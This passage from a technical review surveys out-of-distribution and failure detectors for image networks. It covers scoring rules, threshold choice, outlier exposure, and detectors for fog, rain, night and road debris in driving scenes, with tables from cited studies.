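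The detector can still be useful. In the original example at factor 2, the classifier mislabels 20% of the images the detector flags, compared with 6% of those it accepts. An operator could reasonably treat a flag as a reason for caution, but discarding every flagged answer would be wasteful, because four out of five are right.

### Why the ranking of detectors changes

The two scoring rules differ on 867 of the 2,000 images in the mild example: the 804 brightened images that the network gets right and the 63 originals that it gets wrong. Flagging any of these images counts as correct under one rule and as a mistake under the other. In an invented comparison, detector A responds only to brightness and flags 90% of the brightened images and 5% of the originals, whether or not the network is right. Detector B responds to the network's doubt between classes and flags 150 of the 196 misclassified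 brightened images, 40 of the 63 misclassified originals, and 130 images that the network gets right.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Brightened images flagged, of 1,000 | 900 | 250 |
| Originals flagged, of 1,000 | 50 | 70 |
| Network errors caught, of 259 | 179 | 190 |
| False alarms | 771 | 130 |

A is far better than B at detecting brightened images, but B catches slightly more errors with a sixth as many false alarms.

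Guérin and colleagues found that how six real monitors compared depended on whether they were scored on detecting network errors or shifted data. The monitors were softmax confidence, energy, each of these combined with ReAct, the Mahalanobis detector, and Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the feature vectors of the training images and flags anything outside them. The team compared the monitors in pairs across all 54 scenarios with a statistical test. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall when the team scored the monitors on network errors, but it did not stand out when they were scored on shifted data. The benefit of adding ReAct was also easier to see when the monitors were scored on errors.

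The choice of target also affects which data should define "normal". The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these lay far from the rest of their class in feature space, so they stretched the boxes. Leaving out misclassified training images takes almost no extra work, and it slightly raised the average recall of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor, from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

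Softmax confidence does particularly well under error scoring. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared it with newer methods on many sources of failure, including image corruption at five strengths, and none beat it across the whole range. It was best or close to best on ordinary test images and on every type of shift except new classes. This agrees with the ImageNet-C result above, where softmax confidence recovered once images were labelled by whether the classifier got them wrong.

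### Setting a threshold without knowing the shift

The six-monitor comparison used the threshold with the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the score-based monitors. This gave them an advantage no operator has, because finding that threshold requires knowing the right answers. Dang and colleagues tested what happens without those answers by choosing thresholds on four kinds of data: normal images alone, normal images plus the shift the monitor would later face, normal images plus eight other shifts, and all of these together.

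Thresholds worked best when the team tuned them on both normal images and the shift used in the test. Thresholds tuned without that shift did worse, even when the team added a pool of unrelated shifts. This casts some doubt on published results that assume the shift is known or avoid choosing a threshold. For an operator who cannot predict the threat, the team recommends tuning on normal images alone to maximize the geometric mean of recall and specificity. Specificity is the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts. Tuning for F1 was riskier because in 116 of 864 experiments it produced a threshold that rejected every image.

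Operators can expect fog and snow, so they could collect some foggy images and tune the detector's threshold on them. But Dang and colleagues point out that anyone with examples of a threat would normally train the network on them, leaving the detector to handle the threats that remain unforeseen.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Guérin's group would keep the existing detectors and evaluate them differently. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the more radical argument that a classifier trained only on known classes often lacks the information that out-of-distribution detection needs, whatever score one computes from it.

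The simplest example is a network that separates aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features for dogs almost entirely overlap with those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Scores based on the logits have a different problem because they measure uncertainty about which known label fits. An ordinary ImageNet photograph containing two known objects causes such uncertainty without being abnormal, and a network trained only on cars and trucks can classify a dog as a truck with high confidence.

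The criticism also applies to density models. In one of the paper's examples, the input can be thought of as the brightness of an image. Normal inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and abnormal inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that fits the normal data perfectly flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far below 0 fits the normal data very badly, but it flags the brightest images and reaches 0.92. If the abnormal images were darker instead, with mean −2, the badly fitted model would fall to 0.08 and the perfectly fitted one would stay at 0.86. The best detector therefore depends on what the abnormal inputs look like, which cannot be determined from the training data alone.

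A popular remedy is outlier exposure, which shows the network some abnormal images during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. The training loss is

L = (average loss on normal images) + α · (average loss on outliers)

where the target for each outlier is an equal probability for every class. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, with α = 0.5 and outliers from a set derived from Tiny ImageNet, and compared it with an ordinary ResNet-18. Detection improved on most of the new-class test sets, though not on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%. The shifted images came from CIFAR-10-C and from two other collections with CIFAR-10's kinds of objects. Accuracy on normal images fell too.

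This is probably the paper's most important result for outdoor cameras. Training a network to give low confidence to strange objects may make it recognise fewer familiar objects in fog. A plausible explanation is that training on outliers lowers the network's confidence on a wide range of images, which may include some corrupted pictures of known objects. The experiment used one small network and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss could be quite different elsewhere.

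The strongest argument against using these detectors for covariate shift is that engineers choose architectures and training data to keep predictions the same when noise or position changes. A detector that uses those predictions can register such a change only to the extent that their choices have failed to do this. Li and colleagues conclude that designers should decide whether they want a network to cope with a shift or flag it, and that many would prefer it to cope with mild shifts.

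Some measured failures come from flaws in the test protocol. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which calls its findings complementary to Li's, describes a benchmark whose "abnormal" set included a class the network had trained on. Correcting the protocol raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Logit-based scores such as softmax confidence measure doubt about which known label fits an image. Li argues that this is a poor measure of whether the image comes from a different distribution, but it is a sensible measure of whether the label is wrong. That helps to explain why softmax confidence does well when Guérin's rule decides the labels.

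### Ink on skin photographs

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend rejecting some covariate shifts. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to see a person in a gorilla suit. People in such experiments are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching, and the team found a similar pattern in detectors.

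Researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs free of ink marks, rulers and colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors, in 3,795 configurations, on skin photographs that did contain ink or charts, and on chest X-rays and photographs of industrial parts that had other marks. Most detectors did better when the mark was similar in colour to the lesion. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Across the real ink and chart images, detectors based on features dropped by an average of 7.1 points from similar to dissimilar colours, while those based on confidence dropped by 1.5 points.

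Only 22 photographs in the ink comparison had red ink alone, so the exact size of the effect is unreliable. But two controlled tests support the effect. Digitally recolouring the charts changed detection in the same direction for most detectors. In the X-rays, where the heart appears bright, the Mahalanobis detector found small bright squares more easily than dark ones. When the team darkened the hearts and retrained the networks, the detector found the dark squares more easily.

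The likely cause is that changes in the colour of the marks tended to lie along directions in feature space where the training images vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives less weight to those directions, so even a large change added little to it. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors. Varying the colours during training helped some detectors and hurt others, and strong variation lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. The experiment did not include outdoor scenes, but a detector on a street camera might have the same weakness, since its training images vary greatly in brightness and a harmful change in light could lie along one of the directions given less weight.

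Accuracy fell by about 20 points on photographs with purple ink marks and by 9 points on those with black ink. Anthony and colleagues argue that a covariate shift can hide or distort the evidence a decision needs, even though the right answer stays the same. A network should not be expected to generalise to an image that no longer contains enough information. A right answer on such an image is luck, and the monitor should still reject it.

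### How many right answers are luck?

Anthony and colleagues cite Guérin's group to support their claim that such an image lies outside the model's scope. But D_f contains every input that the network gets right, even by luck, so an alarm on a lucky answer is false by Guérin's definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" in a sense closer to Anthony's, for inputs that don't produce the internal features that the network's answer should be based on.

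Lucky guesses matter more as a network's accuracy falls, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a network recognises a share r of the images and guesses evenly among K classes on the rest. Its accuracy is then r + (1 − r)/K. The CIFAR-10 network has 10 classes and is 37.9% accurate at the strongest brightness, so r is 0.31. Of every 1,000 images, it would classify 379 correctly, about 69 of them by luck, and 310 of the detector's alarms would still be false. At the mildest brightness, only about 22 of the 804 right answers would be lucky guesses. These are only rough estimates, because real networks don't guess evenly. In Guérin's examples, brightened trucks, ships and dogs were often classified as planes.

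A test for malignant lesions has two classes, so a guess is right half the time. If such a network had an accuracy of 70%, the same formula would give r = 0.4, and 30 of every 70 right answers would be lucky guesses. Anthony's argument is therefore strong for a medical test with two outcomes but fairly weak for a mildly brightened picture with ten possible labels. A network that only decides whether the road ahead is clear is closer to the medical case because it also has two outcomes.

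An operator can also use separate scores for unfamiliar inputs and likely errors, each with its own threshold, and accept an answer only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that criticised the detectors, tested this approach on image classifiers in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Adding the out-of-distribution score helped notably when the abnormal images differed greatly from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Their evaluation still counts every accepted out-of-distribution image as a failure, so someone must decide beforehand whether a brightened photograph of a known object is out-of-distribution.

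## Street scenes in fog, rain, snow, night and glare

Keser and colleagues tested detectors on photographs of whole street scenes, some with artificial fog, rain and lens flare and others with real fog, darkness, rain and snow. They count every weather image as abnormal, so a "miss" is any weather image that the detector accepts. Their best detector catches all images with dense artificial fog and nearly all night scenes, but it misses about a third of both the light-fog images and the real-rain images.

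### How a street photograph gets a score

These detectors start from an encoder, the part of a large pre-trained network that turns an image into a vector of features. They don't use the network they protect. Keser and colleagues compared 19 encoders from four families of such pre-trained networks, which they call vision foundation models. Besides CLIP, the families are DINO and DINOv2, which were trained on unlabeled images, and Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt and was trained on images with boxes drawn around objects. The vectors in the main comparison have 512 to 1,536 numbers.

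The team leaves the encoder unchanged and fits a density model to its feature vectors for clear training images. They then score a new image by the negative logarithm of its density under that model.

One of the density models is the Gaussian mixture. The team chose its number of components K by minimising the Akaike information criterion,

AIC(K) = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters and L the likelihood of the fitted model. A single Gaussian over 768 features has 768 means and 295,296 distinct covariance entries, so every extra component adds almost 600,000 to the criterion and is worthwhile only if the fit improves by more than that.

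The other is a normalizing flow, which has no fixed shape. Each of its layers splits the vector f into two halves, f₁ and f₂, and computes

y₁ = f₁

y₂ = f₂ · exp(s(f₁)) + t(f₁)

where s and t are small neural networks and the multiplication runs element by element. The first half passes through unchanged, so s and t can be recomputed from the output and the step undone. Training adjusts s and t until the outputs for clear images follow a standard normal distribution. The density of an image is then the normal density of its output, corrected for how much the layers stretched the space:

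log p(f) = log N(y | 0, I) + Σ s(f₁)ᵢ

with the last sum running over all layers.

The flow adds sensitivity to unusual combinations of features, as an invented example with two features shows. Suppose that among clear images with f₁ = 0.5, the second feature, f₂, averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A well-fitted layer then computes y₂ = 2f₂ − 4. An image with f₂ = 2 has y₂ = 0, the centre of the normal distribution, while one with f₂ = 4 has y₂ = 4 and a score 4²/2 = 8 higher. The same value of f₂ = 4 might be quite ordinary in images with a different f₁.

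### Misses by condition

For the artificial weather, the team fitted its detectors to the Cityscapes training images and used the validation images as the normal data. Foggy Cityscapes adds fog to these photographs using the distance-dependent formula given earlier, which the fog in ImageNet-C does not follow. Two other sets add lens flare or raindrops on the lens.

The images of real weather come from ACDC, which has 4,006 annotated street images taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. Each is paired with a photograph of the same place in clear conditions. For these tests, Keser and colleagues fitted the detectors to ACDC's own clear images, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising a different city or camera.

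The table shows the share of weather images missed (FPR95). The encoders are CLIP's RN50x64, the larger of Grounding DINO's two encoders, and the largest DINOv2 model.

| Condition | CLIP, mixture | CLIP, flow | Grounding DINO, mixture | Grounding DINO, flow | DINOv2, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 76% | 67% | 79% | 36% | 83% |
| Dense artificial fog | 26% | 21% | 17% | 0% | 54% |
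| Artificial lens flare | 62% | 47% | 26% | 5% | 80% |
| Artificial drops on the lens | 1% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Real fog | 6% | 4% | 16% | 8% | 46% |
| Real night | 13% | 23% | 10% | 2% | 31% |
| Real rain | 26% | 22% | 60% | 35% | 58% |
| Real snow | 5% | 3% | 24% | 4% | 28% |

Light fog is the hardest condition for all five detectors. The dense fog is four times as dense as the light fog, so under the distance formula, the fraction of contrast an object keeps in dense fog is the fourth power of the fraction it keeps in light fog. A nearby car that keeps 80% of its contrast in light fog keeps 41% in dense fog, while a more distant pedestrian drops from 50% to 6%. It therefore makes sense that dense fog is easier to detect. But the flow on CLIP features accepts two thirds of light-fog images, even though light fog already halves the pedestrian's contrast.

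With foundation-model features, all 95 combinations of encoder and score had an AUROC above 0.5 in both light and dense fog, although some barely reached 0.55 in light fog. None therefore rated fog as more normal than clear air overall, which was a concern with density models on raw pixels because they tend to favour simple images.

The flow on CLIP features misses only 4% of images with real fog, against 21% of those with dense artificial fog, but this isn't good evidence that real fog is easier to detect. An artificially fogged photograph differs from its original only in the fog. ACDC's foggy and clear images were taken at different times, so the detector could also be responding to changes in traffic, light or season. The two tests also use different sets of clear images to define what is normal.

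The gap between artificial and real weather is largest for rain. The flow on Grounding DINO features detects every image with drops on the lens but misses 35% of ACDC's rain images. Keser and colleagues say those images mostly show wet streets after the rain, with no drops on the camera. They take the gap as a sign that their detectors react more to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene. This explanation fits Grounding DINO's rain results but not CLIP's, because the flow on CLIP features misses 47% of images with lens flare, which arises in the camera, and only 3% of images with real snow.

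Wet streets can be detected too. On the same CLIP features, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training vectors, missed only 14% of the rain images, while the flow missed 22%. At night, the simplest score on those features, an average similarity to the training images, missed 9%, also fewer than the flow. Flows help a lot with Grounding DINO features but only sometimes with CLIP features.

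The best figures in the table are somewhat optimistic because Keser and colleagues selected the two strongest encoders in each family by their results on the test conditions. An engineer choosing an encoder for future weather won't have those results. The strongest detector is also slow. Grounding DINO's larger encoder processed 16 full-size frames a second on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 31 for the CLIP encoder. The team suggests checking only every few frames or shrinking the images.

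DINOv2 does badly almost everywhere, even though its training collection included Cityscapes and ACDC. Keser and colleagues mention the overlap to show that memorised test images don't explain their good results. The overlap may, however, explain why DINOv2 does badly. An encoder trained on streets in all weathers could well produce similar features for a street in sun and in fog, which would help it recognise the street but make the fog harder to detect. This would be an example of the conflict Li and colleagues describe between coping with a shift and flagging it, but nobody has tested the explanation on DINOv2.

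### Standard scores on a segmentation network

Foundation models add a second large network to the vehicle. Taking a score from the perception network already there would require less computation. Keser and colleagues tested seven standard scores on DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes that assigns each pixel a class such as road, car or sky. The table shows four of the seven, followed by two flows on separate encoders. "Inserted objects" are things that an image generator painted into Cityscapes photographs, and "real objects" are cargo, traffic cones and other hazards that a camera recorded on German roads.

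| Score | Dense fog missed | Inserted objects missed | Real objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Entropy | 90% | 86% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbour | 88% | 91% | 78% |
| GradNorm | 6% | 94% | 43% |
| Flow, same type of encoder as Grounding DINO, trained on ImageNet | 35% | 53% | 44% |
| Flow, Grounding DINO encoder | 0% | 2% | 16% |

A detector that flagged images at random would miss 95% of them at this threshold. Energy is therefore no better than chance on dense fog, where its AUROC is 0.49. Entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, is only slightly better.

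Keser and colleagues suggest that logit-based scores fail because small or local anomalies barely change the logits. This could explain the failures on inserted objects, but dense fog covers most of the picture. Perhaps the network still labels most of the road, sky and nearby buildings correctly, with much the same logits as without fog. If detectors are judged by whether they flag the network's errors, some of the energy score's failures to flag fog would then count as correct. The experiment didn't test this by comparing the score with the network's accuracy on the same foggy images.

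GradNorm, by contrast, catches 94% of densely fogged images and every image with drops on the lens, but it is no better than chance at finding inserted objects. A car that relied on it would slow down for fog but not for a strange object in clear air. GradNorm does better on real objects, but it may be detecting differences between drives rather than the objects themselves. The inserted objects appear in the same Cityscapes photographs that count as normal, while the real ones come from separate drives, so a score that reacts to the overall look of an image could tell them apart. Debris hidden by fog and damaged pixels need separate tests.

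Foundation models are not essential for detecting weather, though the large encoders have a clearer advantage on objects. With a ResNet-50 encoder trained only on ImageNet, the flow missed 25% of dense fog images, compared with 53% with CLIP's ResNet-50. But training on Cityscapes alone seems to be too little. When Keser and colleagues used codes from autoencoders trained on Cityscapes as features, every combination of code length and score missed at least 81% of the images with artificial rain.

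### Why distance-based detectors do badly in one test and best in another

The nearest-neighbour score misses 88% of dense-fog images in the table above and 94% of images with artificial rain. Its AUROC on artificial rain is 0.42, so it tends to rate rainy images as slightly more normal than clear ones. Yet in a benchmark of nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, distance-based detectors gave the best and most consistent results overall, followed closely by density models. Detectors that use reconstruction or generative adversarial networks, which learn to generate realistic images, were less reliable.

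The features explain much of the disagreement. In Keser's comparison, the nearest-neighbour score used features from the segmentation network, whose training rewarded it for giving a road the same label whatever the road looked like. The team also tried a very simple similarity score on its other encoders, the average cosine similarity between the new feature vector f and the n training vectors:

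c(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(f, fᵢ)

On features from CLIP's RN50x64, this score missed 30% of dense artificial fog, 3% of artificial rain, 7% of real fog, 5% of real snow and 17% of real rain. Those are good results for such a simple score. If every vector has length one, the average of the cosines is the dot product of f with the mean training vector, so the only property of the training set that affects how images are ranked is its average direction.

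The team used ResNet-50 with three kinds of training, which allows a closer comparison. With the segmentation network's features, the nearest-neighbour score missed 94% of the artificial rain images. The average cosine score missed 59% with CLIP's features and 33% with ImageNet's. The two scores differ, since the first uses only the nearest images and the second uses all of them, but the gap between the CLIP and ImageNet features appears with the same score. The choice of features seems to matter most, and the term "distance-based" doesn't specify it.

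The benchmarks also differ in the test conditions and detectors they include. The one that favoured distance-based detectors used three kinds of added weather and four kinds of adversarial attack, so its overall ranking does not measure performance under weather alone. It compared only reconstruction, density, distance and generative adversarial detectors, so it does not show how distance-based detectors compare with gradient scores such as GradNorm.

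The close second place of density models is less surprising than it looks, because the two families overlap. For a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ over d features,

−log p(f) = ½ (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) + ½ log((2π)ᵈ |Σ|)

Because the last term is the same for every image, ranking images by this density is equivalent to ranking them by their Mahalanobis distance from μ. A benchmark could therefore list the detector under either heading.

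### How alarms compare with actual harm

Keser counts every weather image as abnormal, so the miss rates don't show whether the missed weather would have harmed a model's performance. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured that harm on the same ACDC collection. They took five object detectors, networks that draw a box around each car, bus, truck and person, and trained them on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a large set of driving images. They then tested the detectors on ACDC without adapting them.

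Their measure is mAP50, which is precision averaged over all confidence levels and classes, where a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. The next table compares the relative loss of mAP50, given as a range over the five networks, with the share of images that Keser's flows flag.

| ACDC condition | Flagged, CLIP flow | Flagged, Grounding DINO flow | Loss of mAP50, all classes | Loss for people |
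|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 96% | 92% | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 97% | 96% | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 78% | 65% | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Night | 77% | 98% | 50–63% | 35–49% |

The flow on CLIP features most often flags fog and snow, which did the least harm, and least often flags rain and night, which did the most. Grounding DINO's flow handles night much better but still flags fog far more often than rain. On these figures, an operator who used either flow to decide when to distrust an object detector would get many unnecessary warnings in fog and miss much of the harmful rain.

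ACDC's rain images may show mainly water on the road, but object detectors lose about a quarter of their performance at detecting people on them. Out-of-distribution detectors may therefore need to flag wet streets, even when the weather would seem minor to a driver.

The comparison is rough because it pairs Keser's monitors with networks they were not designed to monitor. It also matches whole conditions rather than individual images, so the rain images that a flow missed could be the ones that did not hurt the networks' performance. The losses include the effect of moving from BDD100K's roads and cameras to ACDC's, and the average gives each of the four classes equal weight, however few examples there are. The night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, against 2,000 cars and 829 people. The figures for people are more reliable than the averages, and they show that fog does slightly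 more harm than the 0–3% suggests.

Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the networks' confidence matched their accuracy. They grouped the predicted boxes by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct boxes. For the three YOLO networks, a fast type of object detector, the average gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition, including night. For DETR, which uses a transformer, the gap rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night.

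YOLO's well-behaved confidence is useful, but it covers only the boxes the network draws. At night the YOLO networks found between 25% and 36% of the people in the images. A person without a box has no confidence value, so a monitor based on box confidence cannot flag the miss. An image-level detector doesn't depend on boxes, which is a good reason to keep one even if its alarms match the harm poorly.

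### Sorting Indian streets by familiarity

Keser and colleagues tested whether their score predicts errors, but not on weather alone. They ran Cityscapes-trained segmentation networks on the Indian Driving Dataset, whose streets differ from German ones in vehicles, objects, layout and weather. They then ranked the Indian images with the flow on Grounding DINO features, kept only the most familiar, and measured the networks' performance again on those.

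Their main measure was mean IoU (intersection over union). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to it, divided by the number that either the network or the true labelling assigns to it. Mean IoU averages this over the classes.

| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
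| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

All three networks do better on images that are more familiar to the flow, and they improve further with each stricter filter. The flow had no access to these networks or their outputs, so an image's familiarity to one model gives some information about another model's errors.

The effect is modest. If we treat mean IoU as an average over images, which is only roughly right, the ResNet-50 network would score about 41.6 on the three quarters of images the filter discards and 49.4 on the quarter it keeps. Comparable networks reach about 80 on Cityscapes, so the network performs far worse even on the most familiar Indian streets. Part of the gain may come from easier scenes, since the other measure in the test, mean accuracy, stopped improving between the 50% and 25% filters for two of the networks.

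The standard alarm would not produce this gain, because the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images flags every Indian image, including the familiar quarter. The score is useful here for ranking images that are all beyond that threshold, and an operator would need some Indian data to set a new one. The test also counts each discarded image as solved, which assumes a backup driver who never fails, as Keser and colleagues acknowledge. A car whose monitor rejected three quarters of the images from an Indian city would be stopped most of the time.

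Weather could be tested in the same way. ACDC has labels for every pixel, so a team could rank the dataset's rain images by the flow's score and check whether a network does worse on the high-scoring ones. That would show whether alarms and errors occur on the same images, which the comparison with Mahin's results cannot show.

### Rejecting pixels instead of whole images

If the monitor rejects only the doubtful parts of an image, the vehicle can still use the rest. Keser and colleagues argue against this approach because false alarms are hard to avoid among so many pixels. A Cityscapes photograph has about 2.1 million pixels, so a threshold that rejects 5% of them would remove about 105,000 from a normal scene.

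The earlier paper *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) applied the Mahalanobis distance to each pixel's output from three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, and used error-based scoring. Each pixel's output contains 19 class values. The team computed a mean and a separate covariance for each class from up to a million training pixels that the network had labelled correctly. They then measured how far a new pixel lies from the class that the network assigns to it.

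The monitor rejects the pixel if this distance exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the coverage, the share of labelled pixels that keep a prediction. It should also lower the risk, which the team defined as one minus the IoU of the remaining pixels. Their example of a safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with coverage of at least 50%.

The results below are for DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101, the network that performed best on unfamiliar streets. KITTI-360 comes from Karlsruhe and A2D2 from south-east Germany.

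| Test images | IoU before rejection | AUROC of the distance | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 81% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 75% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 69% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57% | 0.69 | 0.07% |

On streets close to the training data, the monitor needs to reject almost no pixels to meet the risk limit, but on American and Israeli streets it would have to reject more than 99% of them. The network makes more errors on those streets, and the distance is also worse at detecting them.

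The 15% risk limit exaggerates some of these differences. For the network to keep half of the pixels, the limit would have had to be 15.24% on A2D2 and 28.6% on the American images. The results are also a best case, because the team set its range of thresholds separately for each test image, which it says would not be feasible in a moving car.

These datasets differ in country, camera and labelling rules, and Henriksson and colleagues did not sort them by weather. A2D2, for instance, divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, and the team suspects that this created extra errors. The experiment therefore can't show how fog would affect the distance, but it suggests that a network's ranking on familiar streets may change on unfamiliar ones. PSPNet, the third design in the test, had the highest IoU on Cityscapes, at 82%, but fell to 47% on the American images, ten points behind the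 ResNet-101 network.

PSPNet's risk also rose on several of the test sets as the rejection threshold became stricter, although rejection is supposed to lower risk. This happened because the monitor was removing correctly classified pixels and leaving misclassified ones in place.

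## Road debris in fog, and faults in the camera itself

A crate on a foggy road combines a semantic shift (the crate) with a covariate shift (the fog). The car has to find the crate even though the fog has changed how everything around it looks. A single score for the whole image can't show where the crate is, so researchers score each pixel and look for small regions that stand out, a task called anomaly segmentation.

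Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, tested debris detection and a fog alarm on the same images. A car could slow down in time if the alarm responded before debris detection got worse, but for one of the two debris detectors, the alarm came too late.

### Scoring debris pixel by pixel

The images come from Lost and Found, a set of German street photographs with small obstacles on the road. The obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels, or about 2,500 of the 2.1 million in a full image.

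Both debris detectors are segmentation networks that learned the Cityscapes classes without seeing any examples of debris. U3HS is a convolutional network and Prior2Former (P2F) is a transformer. For each pixel, the network outputs a positive number κₖ for each of the K known classes, which acts as a count of the evidence for that class. The pixel's uncertainty is

u = K / Σₖ κₖ

Cityscapes has 19 classes. If κ is 1 for every class, u is 1. If κ is 172 for "road" and 1 for each of the other 18 classes, u is 19/190 = 0.1. Debris should provide little evidence for any class, so its pixels should have a high u.

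The main measure is average precision (AP). Lowering the threshold step by step raises recall, the share of debris pixels that the detector flags, and usually lowers precision, the share of flagged pixels that are debris. AP averages the precision over these steps:

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at step n. Random scores give an AP equal to the share of debris pixels, here about 0.1%.

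Debris researchers treat the anomaly as the positive class, so their FPR95 is a false-alarm rate, the share of normal pixels that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of anomalous pixels. In the whole-image tests above, FPR95 was a miss rate. Lower is better in both cases.

Debris covers so few pixels that even a low FPR95 can mean many false alarms. At an FPR95 of 1%, a detector would flag about 2,400 debris pixels and 21,000 normal ones in a full Lost and Found image, so only about a tenth of the flagged pixels would be debris. Many benchmarks score only the road region, and *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that this hides detections elsewhere that would cause false alarms in use.

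### Debris detection and the fog alarm at three fog densities

Schmidt and colleagues added fog to Lost and Found with the method behind Foggy Cityscapes, in which an object's contrast fades with distance. Their fog alarm uses the U3HS encoder, which produces a feature vector Zᵢⱼ at each position of an H × W grid. The team averaged these vectors over the image,

Z′ = (1/HW) Σᵢⱼ Zᵢⱼ

and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the averages from the training images.

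In the table below, β is the fog density per metre. The first row is calculated from the distance formula, and the other rows are the team's measurements.

| | No fog | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast left at 50 metres | 100% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| U3HS, debris AP | 55.8% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| U3HS, debris FPR95 | 26.1% | 45.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| P2F, debris AP | 66.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
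| P2F, debris FPR95 | 16.8% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Fog alarm, AUROC | – | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Fog alarm, FPR95 | – | 92.3% | 84.6% | 47.8% |

U3HS gets worse before the fog is dense enough for the fog alarm to be useful. In the lightest fog, U3HS's share of wrongly flagged pixels rises from 26% to 45%, the worst value in the table, and its AP has already fallen by two thirds of its largest drop. The alarm's FPR95 at that density is 92.3%, close to the 95% expected from guessing.

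Schmidt and colleagues do not state which class counts as positive in the alarm's FPR95. If clear images are the positive class, an alarm set to accept 95% of them detects about 8% of images in the lightest fog, 15% in the middle fog and 52% in the densest. If foggy images are the positive class, an alarm set to detect 95% of them would also go off on 92%, 85% and 48% of clear images, respectively. In either case, the alarm cannot protect a car that relies on U3HS in light fog.

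P2F hardly needs that protection, because its AP rises slightly with fog and its FPR95 stays between 15% and 18%. If the fog alarm were used only to warn of failing debris detection, nearly all of its alarms would be unnecessary with P2F. Replacing U3HS with P2F would therefore help much more than adding the alarm.

The test probably understates how much fog harms the detection of distant debris. An obstacle 20 metres away covers about 25 times as many pixels as the same obstacle at 100 metres, so near objects dominate both measures. In the densest fog, the near obstacle keeps 67% of its contrast and the far one only 14%. A fast car needs to detect the far one, but a detector could miss it with little effect on AP. Counting the obstacles detected at each distance would show whether P2F is as robust as the two measures suggest.

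### Is light fog harmless?

Schmidt and colleagues suggest that fog which is hard to detect may also matter less. They base this on how well the two networks label known classes in Foggy Cityscapes:

| Fog density | Fog alarm, AUROC | Fog alarm, FPR95 | P2F, mean IoU | U3HS, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.005 | 0.68 | 84.3% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.87 | 44.8% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| β = 0.02 | 0.99 | 7.0% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

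Here the alarm does improve as the networks get worse. The team reports that the alarm's FPR95 and the network's mean IoU have a correlation of 0.97 for P2F and 0.99 for U3HS. But each correlation uses only three points, and three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values would correlate as strongly as 0.97, positively or negatively, about one time in six.

The debris results also contradict the suggestion for U3HS, because its FPR95 for debris is worst in the lightest fog. A monitor designer who tested U3HS only on the known classes would conclude that light fog does it little harm, and would accept an alarm that ignores light fog.

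The fog alarm also works much better on Cityscapes than on Lost and Found, with an FPR95 of 7% versus 48% in the densest fog. This is probably because the team fitted the mixture to Cityscapes. Clear images from Lost and Found may already get somewhat unusual scores, which narrows the gap between clear and foggy images. A fog alarm could lose accuracy in the same way when a car moves to new streets.

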